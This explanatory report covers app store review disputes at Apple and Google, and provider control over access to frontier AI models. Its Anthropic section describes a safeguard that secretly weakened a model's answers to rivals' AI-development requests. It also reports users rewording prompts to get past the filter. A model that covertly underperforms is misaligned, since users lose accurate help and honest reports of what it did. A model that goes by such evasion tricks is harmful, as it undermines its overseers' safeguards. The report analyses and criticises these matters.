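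Over the following months Apple told the makers of these apps to stop using MDM or leave the store. In April 2019 The New York Times, working with the data firm Sensor Tower, reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for screen time and parental control. The removed apps included OurPact, which had more than three million downloads.

Apple replied the next day that MDM was too invasive for this use. It can give an outside company access to a phone's location, e-mail accounts, camera permissions and browsing history. That is acceptable when an employer owns the phone but risky when an app maker has the same access to a child's phone. Apple said it had started looking into the problem in early 2017 and changed its guidelines that summer, more than a year before it released Screen Time. It also said it gave developers 30 days to comply and acted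 for security reasons, not to block competition.

A careless or dishonest company could do a lot of harm with the access that mobile device management (MDM) gives it to children's phones. But Apple had approved these apps for years, and it did not strictly need a ban to address the risk. In June 2019 it changed its guidelines to let parental control companies use MDM in limited cases, provided they asked for permission and did not sell or share the data. Apple could have adopted this less restrictive alternative, a measure that gives about the same protection with less harm to competition, before removing any apps. The timing of the 2017 rule is a little weaker as evidence in Apple's favor than it seems, because the company may already have been planning Screen Time by then.

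The US House antitrust subcommittee described some of Apple's internal e-mails in its October 2020 report. After the Times article appeared, Tor Myhren, Apple's head of marketing communications, called it incriminating and asked whether it was true. The communications team asked Tim Cook, the chief executive, to approve the message that the removals were about children's privacy, not competition. The subcommittee also noted that Apple restored many of the apps on the day the press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating it.

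These e-mails are weaker evidence than they look. A company with innocent motives would also want its chief executive to approve a reply to a damaging front-page story, and Myhren's question suggests he didn't know why Apple had removed the apps. Neither message shows that anyone told the reviewers to remove apps to help Screen Time. The better evidence of mixed motives is that Apple tolerated the risk until it had its own product, then adopted a milder rule once regulators took an interest.

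Kaspersky, whose Safe Kids app lost features under the same policy, complained to Russia's competition agency in March 2019. The agency found that Apple had abused its dominant position and fined it about $12 million in 2021. That year Apple gave developers an official interface to Screen Time, its own tool, which had already been on every new iPhone for three years. Apps can use the interface to limit what a child opens without controlling the whole phone or letting their makers learn which apps the child uses. This protects children better than either the ban or the conditional permission.

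### Apps that build other apps

Apple's next dispute of this kind concerned "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), the technology news site The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple was refusing updates to several apps that do this, including Replit and Vibecode, unless their makers changed them. Replit was then worth $9 billion. VibecodedThis, a website that covers these tools, says the freeze began in January and that Apple later removed some apps altogether.

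Apple relied on guideline 2.5.2, which prohibits an app from downloading, installing or running code that changes what it or another app does. The rule addresses a common fraud in which a developer gets a harmless app approved, such as a calculator, then turns it into a fake bank. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for such switches in 2025, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). An app that builds whatever its user asks for is hard to review under this system because Apple's reviewers can't inspect programs that don't exist yet.

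Apple said that it had not singled out vibe coding. A blogger asked in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* why Apple had blocked only the apps' updates when, if they broke a longstanding rule, it should have rejected the apps themselves long before. Apple may have blocked only updates because removing a popular app harms its users more, though blocking updates leaves them with a version whose bugs nobody can fix. Apple might also have overlooked the problem while the tools were obscure. VibecodedThis reports that submissions to the App Store rose 84% in a year, and The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates* says that the increase in new apps had slowed approvals.

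Apple also had a commercial reason to object. Someone who builds a web app with Replit can share it without going through the App Store, where Apple might earn a commission. heise's *Apple blocks updates for vibe-coding apps* observed that Apple had just made a big push into AI-assisted programming itself, mainly through Xcode, the Mac program developers use to write iPhone apps.

According to The Information, Apple was ready to approve Replit's updates if previews of a user's new program opened in an outside browser instead of inside Replit. This makes sense for security, because browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the phone, and it makes Replit only somewhat less convenient. Apple reportedly wanted Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices. The safety case for that is weaker, since Apple would still review any such app before the public could get it from the store.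 A tool that makes iPhone apps also competes directly with Apple's Xcode.

Guideline 2.5.2 makes an exception for apps that teach programming, which may download code in limited circumstances if the user can see and edit all of it. Apple's Swift Playground, which is partly a teaching tool, lets people write an app on an iPad and run it there. Letting a rival's tool do the same under the same conditions would be good evidence that Apple applies the rule evenly.

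### Notarisation, or review outside the store

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act made Apple open the iPhone to other app stores in March 2024. Apple still inspects every app those stores distribute, a process it calls notarisation. Software scans the app for malware, and a person checks it against a shorter set of guidelines than Apple uses for its own store, mainly to see that it works, does what its maker says and doesn't defraud or spy on people. Apple then signs the app, and iPhones won't install an app without that signature. Apple doesn't judge whether the app is tasteful or useful, though it can when reviewing apps for its own store. On the Mac, where people have always been able to install software from anywhere, notarisation is entirely automatic.

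This arrangement protects people who use a careless store, but it also means a store competing with Apple's needs Apple's approval for itself and everything in it. Epic Games ran into this in July 2024, when it submitted its own store. Epic said Apple had rejected the store twice because its "Install" button looked too much like Apple's "Get" button and its label for in-app purchases was also too similar to Apple's. Apple was concerned that customers might confuse the two stores. That is a fair concern, because Apple has spent years telling people its store is safe, and confused customers could trust Epic's store because of Apple's reputation.

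Apple objected that the buttons in Epic's store resembled its own, but Epic's wording was already standard on other stores, including Google Play, whose button also says "Install". Once Epic complained publicly, Apple approved the store the same day and asked Epic to change the buttons in a later version. Apple evidently didn't consider the resemblance dangerous enough to keep the store off people's phones. It may also have feared the European Commission, so the quick approval doesn't prove that the objection was insincere.

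In June 2024, Apple similarly kept UTM SE out of the App Store and refused to notarise it for other stores. UTM SE is a free app that lets a phone imitate an old computer and run its software. Its developers said that Apple had cited guideline 2.5.2, the rule it later used against Replit. Apple changed its mind within weeks. UTM SE hardly competes with anything Apple sells, so the refusal probably came from a broad rule and not from rivalry. Still, developers whose apps run new code can't count on escaping Apple's objections by moving to another store.

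In August 2026 Apple announced new terms for EU developers, which it said settled its disagreements with the European Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The terms include a 5% commission on digital transactions in apps distributed outside its store, according to *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (2026). Because Apple earns something from these apps, it has a little less to gain from refusing them.

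### Android asks developers for their names

For apps from outside its store, Google's developer verification checks who made the app, not what it does. Developers must register their identity with Google, and phones with Google's services will block the normal installation of apps from anyone who hasn't. These phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a free store for open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News (2026).

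Google's security case for registering developers is that a criminal whose app it blocks can release a new one under another name the next day, and registration makes this slower and riskier. Regardless of registration, Google scans installed apps for malware with Play Protect, which warned people against Aptoide's store in 2018. In 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, and its fraud protection blocked 266 million risky installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps. When Google announced developer verification in 2025, it said it had found over 50 times as much malware in apps from the open internet as in Google Play.

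These figures show that the threat is large and that Google already stops much of it without knowing who made the apps. They don't show how much more Google would stop by checking identities, which depends on how many attackers return under new names and how easily they can buy or borrow someone else's identity documents. Google could make a stronger case by publishing how often the same people made different malicious apps.

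F-Droid, which has about 5,000 apps and millions of users, called Google's plan to verify Android developers an "existential" threat, according to daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google's Android developer verification plan is an 'existential' threat*. It objected to the $25 fee and to the demand for official identification, which some volunteers who write free software don't want to provide. F-Droid's larger problem is that the plan ties each app to a single digital signature. F-Droid builds many of its apps from the published source code and signs them itself, so the same app can have one signature on F-Droid and another elsewhere. If the author registers the app, F-Droid's copy stops installing, and F-Droid can't register it without taking control of something that belongs to the author.

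Google automatically registers 99% of apps on Google Play, according to its *Android developer verification*, because it already knows their developers. Nearly all the extra work therefore falls on developers who had avoided Google's store. This follows naturally from building the new system on an old one and doesn't show that Google wanted to hurt other stores, but it makes those stores less attractive to developers.

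Google changed the plan after the objections. It added an account that lets students and hobbyists share apps with a limited number of devices without full verification. It also promised an "advanced flow" for people who still want to install an app from an unregistered developer. As Google described it in March, users must turn on developer settings, restart the phone and wait a day before they can proceed. The delay is meant to hinder scammers, who often talk victims through an installation by phone and can rarely keep them frightened for 24 hours. It also means that new F-Droid users may have to wait until the next day to install an app, and many won't bother.

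The Android Developers Blog (2026) reported that verification opened to all developers in March 2026, and that by June registered apps covered nearly all installs from Google Play and a large majority from elsewhere. Google set 30 September 2026 as the date for phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to begin enforcing the rule. This first stage covers installs from Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google plans to extend the rule worldwide in 2027 and apply it to apps from any source, so it would first apply to installs from F-Droid that year.

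### Rival stores inside Google Play

While Google was tightening the rules for apps outside its store, a US court made it admit other stores. A jury found for Epic in December 2023, and the following October Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores in Google Play and let them offer its catalogue of apps. Google appealed and lost, then agreed a worldwide settlement with Epic that would have replaced the order. Donato was repeatedly sceptical, and the companies withdrew the proposal on 15 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google was forced to open the Play Store*. The original order took effect a week later.

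Aptoide, the Portuguese company that had fought Google over Play Protect's warnings, was the first to use it. Google had removed Aptoide's store from Google Play more than a decade earlier, but people in the United States can now search for Aptoide Games there and install it like any other app.

Donato let Google take reasonable steps to make sure that the stores it admits and their apps are secure and legal, and charge a fee based on its actual costs. If a store challenges a requirement, Google has to prove that it is strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. In 2019, by contrast, the parental control companies could complain only to Apple and had no way to make it justify the MDM rule. This burden of proof is light when Google's reasons are good, because it already has the evidence about malware.

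An app store that wants access to Google's catalogue must pay Google $5,000 for a security and policy review and renew every year. The store must register as an organisation and keep malware under 1%, measured over a rolling 30 days. It may not use the catalogue to serve people outside the United States or charge extra for apps it gets only from the catalogue.

A fee of $5,000 is trivial for Epic or Amazon but a real expense for a volunteer project that gives its apps away. The malware limit is a sensible kind of rule because a store can measure and dispute the number, but its effect depends on whether it counts apps or installs. In a store with 400,000 apps, the number Aptoide claims for its main catalogue, 1% of apps would be 4,000 infected ones, while 1% of installs could come from a single popular game. The choice of scanner also matters, because if it is Play Protect, a store could lose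 its place over the same sort of flag that Aptoide went to court over.

Google (2026) announced in June that it plans to introduce a Registered App Stores programme in Britain later in 2026, which will make it easier to install app stores that meet its safety criteria. As with verification, Google will write the criteria for its own competitors.

### Britain's promises of fair review

In October 2025 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows it to impose rules on them. For app review, it accepted commitments from the companies instead. According to the CMA, both have been committed since 1 April 2026 to reviewing apps in Britain fairly and not discriminating against apps that compete with their own.

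In *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), the CMA explained that it believed both companies already had processes for fair review, but that many developers didn't trust them to follow these. This distrust made developers and their investors less willing to build products that compete with Apple's or Google's. The CMA had not found that reviewers were cheating. If the CMA is right about the effect of this distrust, review can protect the owner's products even when every decision is fair, because some rivals never submit an app.

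In *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), Apple promises not to put its own competitive interests ahead of developers'. A team independent of those that make Apple's apps will review submissions and aim to decide 90% of them within 24 hours. Developers can appeal decisions and challenge the guidelines themselves, which would have been useful to the makers of parental control apps. Google made similar promises and argued that it has no reason to discourage good apps, because developers already tend to build for the iPhone first. That is true of most apps, but trust matters most for rival app stores and payment services, which take money away from Google Play.

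Both companies will publish figures. Apple's will include how many appeals British developers made against rejections and how many succeeded, which its worldwide report leaves out. But neither company has promised separate figures for apps that compete with its own, which the old figures also lacked. The speed target allows 10% of reviews to take longer than a day, so Apple could still meet it after holding back an update for two months, as it reportedly did with the vibe coding apps. Both companies also report confidentially to the CMA, which could address both problems by asking for a list of rejected and delayed apps in the categories where Apple or Google has a product.

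Competitors wanted more than the fairness commitments Apple and Google made to the CMA. Epic Games said the commitments "fail to open the mobile app ecosystem to real competition", according to PocketGamer.biz's *CMA secures fairness commitments from Apple and Google for UK app stores*. The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents developers, objected to the terms on access to iPhone features, under which Apple will weigh requests partly against its own "platform priorities". The coalition wanted an explicit ban on refusing access because Apple has, or plans, a competing product. Such a ban would have applied to the Screen Time dispute, which arose because outside apps lacked a feature that Apple's own tool had.

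Google promised its first British figures, on submissions and rejections from April to June, by 30 September 2026. Its figures on appeals and Apple's first public report on app review are due by the end of March 2027. In late November, the CMA's summary of its work on mobile platforms listed the commitments as in force but gave no results. The CMA says it will impose formal requirements if the commitments don't work.

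## Why did Anthropic limit what its model does for people building AI models?

App store reviewers judge finished products, but a company that sells AI models can affect its competitors while they are still building theirs, because programmers now use these models to write the software that trains new ones. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model open to the general public. Besides visible filters for hacking and biology, it had a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The safeguard would deliberately weaken the answers given to anyone doing that work, and Anthropic had decided not to tell them.

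### Two days in June

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, the safety report it publishes with each major release. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reprinted the passage within a day. Anthropic's examples of restricted work were pretraining pipelines (the software that turns huge amounts of text into a new model), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads the job over many chips) and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering such requests itself, but less well.

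Anthropic named three ways of limiting the model. Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model reads it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the company adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights on top of the model, so the company can switch in a version that is worse at a chosen kind of task.

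It is evidently hard to weaken a model this way without breaking it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at its own reasoning. The company monitors its models for signs of distress and found some in those prototypes, but says the version it launched caused no increase.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a lot of interference for those few organisations. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, around 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more than average, and at ten times the average the share would be about 3%.

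Nathan Lambert, who works on open models (ones whose weights anyone can download), called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, as well as former Anthropic staff. One former employee, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable 5 would turn "a bit dumb" when asked for help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Such a project falls outside the scope Anthropic described, though a filter could still flag it by mistake.

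On 10 June Anthropic apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company promised to send flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, as it did with flagged biology and hacking requests. It revised the system card the next day and listed the changes at the front.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically and notify the user. The conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the classifiers read the whole conversation and will find the original request again. They also read files, search results and anything else the model sees, so a block can come from material the user never typed, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns.

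Companies that build their own software on Claude use the API, an interface that lets one program call another. By default, the API refuses a restricted request and returns a reason code, in this case "frontier_llm". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer can instead have requests fall back automatically to a model Anthropic recommends, or name up to three models to try in order. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model. The developer pays for the fallback's answer as well as the refused request.

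One of Anthropic's own tests gives a rough idea of how much help an AI developer loses. The company asks each model to make a language model's training code run faster and averages the results over about 30 attempts. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the classifiers, made the code about 70 times faster, and the older Opus 4.7 made it 51 times faster. Opus 4.8, which tended to stop after one round of improvements, made it about 33 times faster. A rival that falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore still gets a great deal of help, though less than Mythos 5 would give.

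Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, used a similar point to defend Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without the safeguards the public wouldn't have had Fable 5 at all and would have stayed on Opus, so a user who occasionally drops back to Opus is no worse off than before. This is a good answer for most users, but it works less well for a competitor, which has to keep up with Anthropic's own researchers, who have the stronger model all day.

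### Is it dangerous to speed up AI development?

Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard. It worried that AI development as a whole might go too fast, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It also worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

If speed is the danger, Anthropic's own research matters at least as much as anyone else's. But Anthropic wrote in the card that its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work. One example it gave was an investigation into a new way of steering models, which is AI research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers.

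Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, built his objection on this. He argued that a company that wants to slow down AI's improvement of itself should stop using its best model for AI research and let everybody else use it. By definition, he said, the frontier would then stop advancing, and nobody would gain a dangerous lead. (Howard doesn't want AI to slow down. He was describing what he thought Anthropic's stated belief required.)

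Howard's rule wouldn't quite do what he says, because other companies could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The rule would also bring more companies close to the frontier, including some that may be less careful than Anthropic. But he is right about consistency, since a company that thinks speed is dangerous has more control over its own speed than over anyone else's.

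Anthropic's other findings in June also somewhat weaken the case for worrying about speed. Under its safety policy, the company assesses whether a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a top research team. It concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't, because the model was not close to replacing senior researchers and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. METR, which tests AI models independently, thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

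Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic's view that the model was strong enough at AI research to keep from its rivals, but not strong enough to count as a research risk under its own policy. Both judgements can be right, since a model can speed up many small tasks long before it can run a project. Withholding it from a few rivals also harms Anthropic far less than withholding it from its own researchers, so a lower bar for rivals makes equal sense as a precaution and as a way to stay ahead. Anthropic has released two stronger versions since June, which strengthens both the worry about speed and Howard's objection.

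If the danger is other developers' poor safeguards, Anthropic can exempt itself without contradiction, provided its own safeguards are better. But it should then also exempt any developer whose safeguards are as good, and it doesn't offer to. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for trusted access, but Anthropic lists no such programme for AI developers, including university groups that study training methods and non-profits that train models for safety research.

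This gap has a practical reason. To vet another AI developer, Anthropic would have to examine that developer's security and unreleased plans, which few competitors would allow. Anthropic would also be deciding which competitors could use its best product. An outside body could do the vetting, but Anthropic would have to accept its decisions.

The card also gives a safety reason that doesn't depend on other companies' standards. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a misaligned Claude, meaning one with aims its makers didn't intend, would sabotage research at other AI companies. It thinks the safeguard reduces this risk further, because other developers have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. In its original form, however, the safeguard itself let Claude weaken rivals' research without their knowledge.

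### The contract already forbids it

Anthropic also pointed out that its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. A filter enforces this rule against the people most willing to break it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later made clear that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, and he says contract terms and account bans are almost useless against them.

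The terms do contain this rule, but it is commercial. It would stop even the most careful AI company from using Claude to build a competitor, and it doesn't cover someone who builds a dangerous system that isn't a competitor. The rule therefore explains why Anthropic feels entitled to block these requests, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous. After the reversal, Fortune reported that Anthropic would keep downgrading some requests, partly because of this rule.

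Some of Anthropic's wording is commercial too. In a heading in section 7.6 of the system card, Anthropic calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". That may only be shorthand for the clause in the contract, so it is weak evidence of motive. The definitions of the API's reason codes are stronger evidence, because Anthropic wrote them to tell customers what each filter is for. The "cyber" and "bio" codes cover requests that could enable harm, while the "frontier_llm" code covers requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models".

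Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable for any company to stop customers from using its best product to build a competitor, so his defence doesn't depend on safety. He describes Anthropic's motive as "a little from column A, a little from column B", meaning both safety and competition, and he criticised the company for presenting the measure as purely about safety. Ball raised a similar concern, writing that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If Ball is right, a company that mixes the two motives makes it harder for others to warn about real dangers.

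Anthropic stated both reasons in the same passage of the card, so it is hard to call safety a pretext. It is less clear how much each reason contributed, or whether Anthropic would have built the filter for safety alone.

### Does the limit follow risk or rivalry?

Anthropic restricts help with chip design, even though a company that only designs chips doesn't compete with Claude. This fits a worry about the overall pace of AI better than a wish to hold back competing models, although better chips would eventually help competitors too. The filter is also narrow. Anthropic says it shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research, and a company that only wanted to hold back rivals could have restricted much more, such as help with adapting open models that compete with Claude. But a wider filter would have driven away far more paying customers, so the narrowness doesn't rule out a commercial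 motive.

Anthropic has since applied the limit to only some models. Opus 5 answers questions about frontier AI development, while the stronger Opus 5.5 passes some of them to Opus 5. Anthropic says it sets each model's safeguards according to its capability. A company worried about risk would do this, but so would a company worried about competitors, because it would least want them to have its strongest model.

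Comparing how the model responds to different kinds of developers would be more informative. If the worry is weak safeguards, a developer with a good safety record should get more help than one with none, even if both compete with Anthropic. If the worry is competition, a close rival should get less help than a distant one, whatever its safety record. The public rules make no such distinctions, but Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by considering "account trust signals". It doesn't say what these signals are or whether the AI development filter uses them. They could be used to let trustworthy researchers through or to single out rivals.

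Anthropic's commercial position in June gave people another reason for suspicion. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and investors in an AI company care how long its lead will last. Anthropic would have had a commercial interest in protecting that lead whether or not its safety reasons were sincere, so the timing is weak evidence of which motive led to the limits.

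### Why Anthropic hid it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. If people see a notice each time the filter catches a request, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. The company then has to widen the filter to catch the reworded versions, and it catches more innocent requests as a result. Anthropic said that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch sooner with very few false positives.

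Users started experimenting once the notices appeared. Mowshowitz quotes one who said that research on how models work got through as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumes that most such stories are jokes or guesses, but they illustrate how the notices could help users find ways around the safeguard. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that more harmless requests would trigger it.

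The argument is reasonable, but it underestimates the people the safeguard was aimed at. A well-funded laboratory can measure how fast its training code runs, or give Fable 5 and another model the same task. If Fable 5 kept doing badly only on AI development, the laboratory would work out why. A student who got one poor answer could not, so the secrecy would have worked best against the people Anthropic had least reason to fear.

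While the safeguard was hidden, users couldn't check Anthropic's claim that it produced very few false positives. Since the reversal, people can report a wrong flag with a command in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), a thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic also learns from these reports where its filter goes wrong.

Because the safeguard was hidden, users could also suspect that it had caused any poor answer they got. Suppose Fable 5 answered 3% of requests poorly for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard caused poor answers to another 0.03%. The safeguard would then account for only about one poor answer in a hundred, but users couldn't tell which one. Mowshowitz thought a visible filter that fired ten times as often would do less damage than a hidden one that made a large share of customers nervous. Customers already had some reason to be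 nervous. Sharon Goldman noted that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it perform worse.

Lambert went further in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". He feared the next step would be a model that manipulates a workplace it considers unsafe, though he said Anthropic hadn't done this. He accepted the visible filters for biology and hacking as consistent, and asked why Anthropic didn't have one for AI research. Anthropic did almost exactly that the next day. His other complaint, that the measure amounted to "market entrenchment", applies to the visible version too. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

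Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't waited until it had a proper filter, if safety came first. Anthropic explained that it wanted to release the model quickly. Waiting would have kept a useful model from everyone because of a rule that affected very few requests. But this means that Anthropic chose secrecy largely for convenience, and neither safety concerns nor competition with other companies required it.

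### How the biology filter differs

Anthropic had much less to gain from its biology filter than from limiting help with building AI models. Biologists are customers who don't compete with Anthropic to sell AI models, so turning them away mostly costs the company money. Yet at launch it openly blocked almost all biology questions, a far larger restriction than the one on AI development.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also cites evidence from outside the company, a 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Harmless and harmful work can look alike in this field. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For AI development, Anthropic cites its own risk report in the card and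 says it is uncertain how severe the danger is.

Anthropic has also published more about the biology filter's mistakes. It had deliberately included a safety margin, temporarily blocking requests that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. In August, after consulting internal and external experts, it narrowed the margin, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%. If the new version catches everything it should, about six in seven of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by the company's own later standard. The company checked that the new version still generally blocks dangerous and dual-use research.

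Anthropic has also loosened the hacking filter. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets people search source code for security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says its cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

No comparable figure exists for the AI development filter. Anthropic says only that it measures a low volume of false positives there. A filter that flags very little will produce few false positives even if many of its flags are wrong. If it flagged 0.03% of traffic and half of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag only 0.015% of traffic, but half of the refusals AI developers received would be mistakes. The share of flags that are wrong would be more useful to developers, and the August biology update made it possible to estimate that share for biology.

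### What became of the limit

Anthropic kept the limit in Fable 5.1. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 describes the limit as covering a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel here is a small program that performs one mathematical operation efficiently on a particular chip. Pretraining pipelines, which came first in the June list, are no longer among the examples. Both lists give only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic has narrowed the filter.

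Anthropic doesn't say which chips it considers non-standard. If it means any chips not made by Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, the rule would heavily affect Chinese companies that train on domestic chips because American export controls restrict what they can buy. That would fit Anthropic's statement that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries. The rule would also affect any Western company trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

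Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. This doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped the AI development limit, because the summary of Fable 5.1's system card also mentions only those two, and Fable 5.1 has the limit.

The limit seems to have been new in the industry. Lambert wrote in June that Anthropic's safeguards were changing access to frontier AI in a way never seen before with modern language models. Mowshowitz objected that every AI company quietly suppresses some answers, such as sexual or violent ones. He is right, but those limits don't single out people who build competing products, and neither writer names another provider whose filter does. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing ones, but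 a contract term doesn't intercept individual requests.

If other providers have no such filter, a developer whom Fable 5 turns away can take the same request to one of them. This limits the harm to Anthropic's competitors and the safety benefit in the same proportion. The safety benefit and Anthropic's advantage both depend on how much better Fable 5 is than the next model available.

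## Who decides which companies may use the strongest AI models?

Anthropic's filter on AI development blocks individual requests, but a model provider can also refuse a whole company by ending its contract or by keeping the strongest model for organisations the provider has picked. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have given four kinds of reasons for refusing companies or announcing that they would: a model is dangerous, computing power is short, a customer can't be trusted to keep to its contract, or a customer is about to join a rival.

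### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Most companies that build AI products don't train their own models, because that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Instead, they pay a provider for the requests their software sends to its model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, had built their business around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those three also sell finished products, which can compete with their customers' products. A company that builds a coding agent on Claude, for example, buys access to the model from Anthropic, which sells its own coding agent, Claude Code.

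Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites these figures in arguing for new rules on providers. OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023, so the shares change quickly and may have changed again.

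Providers also own stakes in some of their customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to treat Harvey's competitors worse. Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that it has done so, but they cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company moved a start-up back in the queue for scarce chips so it could serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

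### Who gets the models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give the people who maintain important software a head start in defending it.

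Anthropic's 11 named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. The newcomers included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

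This is a sensible way to ration a tool for finding software flaws, but it favours large companies. A start-up with a clever new security product misses out because it has no code that 100 million people depend on. Its first release sets off a SmartScreen warning for much the same reason, since hardly anyone uses it yet.

OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that OpenAI gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, so they can hunt for bugs, study malware and analyse attacks.

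Neither programme clearly shuts out competing model makers. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, and Google was in Glasswing from the start, though it has also invested billions in Anthropic. The programmes matter more for competition among security companies. Their advantage used to come mainly from their staff, data and infrastructure, as Axios notes. It now comes partly from which models they can use. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview during the two months that other organisations spent lobbying Anthropic for it.

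Sceptics suspected that safety wasn't the only reason for keeping the group small. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described the theory that Anthropic couldn't handle the demand. Lee thought this accusation had grown louder as outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was and Anthropic's service ran into reliability problems. Anthropic has said its only reason was safety.

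In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to selected Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, so it presumably needs slightly less computing power per request. A shortage of computing power therefore can't explain why Anthropic held back only Mythos 5, but the missing safeguards can. Anthropic could still have had both reasons in April and May, when there was no public version.

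Axios also observes that selective access lets both companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell freely, while they consider going public. But a company can profit from a restriction that is also necessary. This criticism would be stronger if a provider had refused applicants with good security because they were competitors, and Axios describes no such refusal. Anthropic has kept the practice for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

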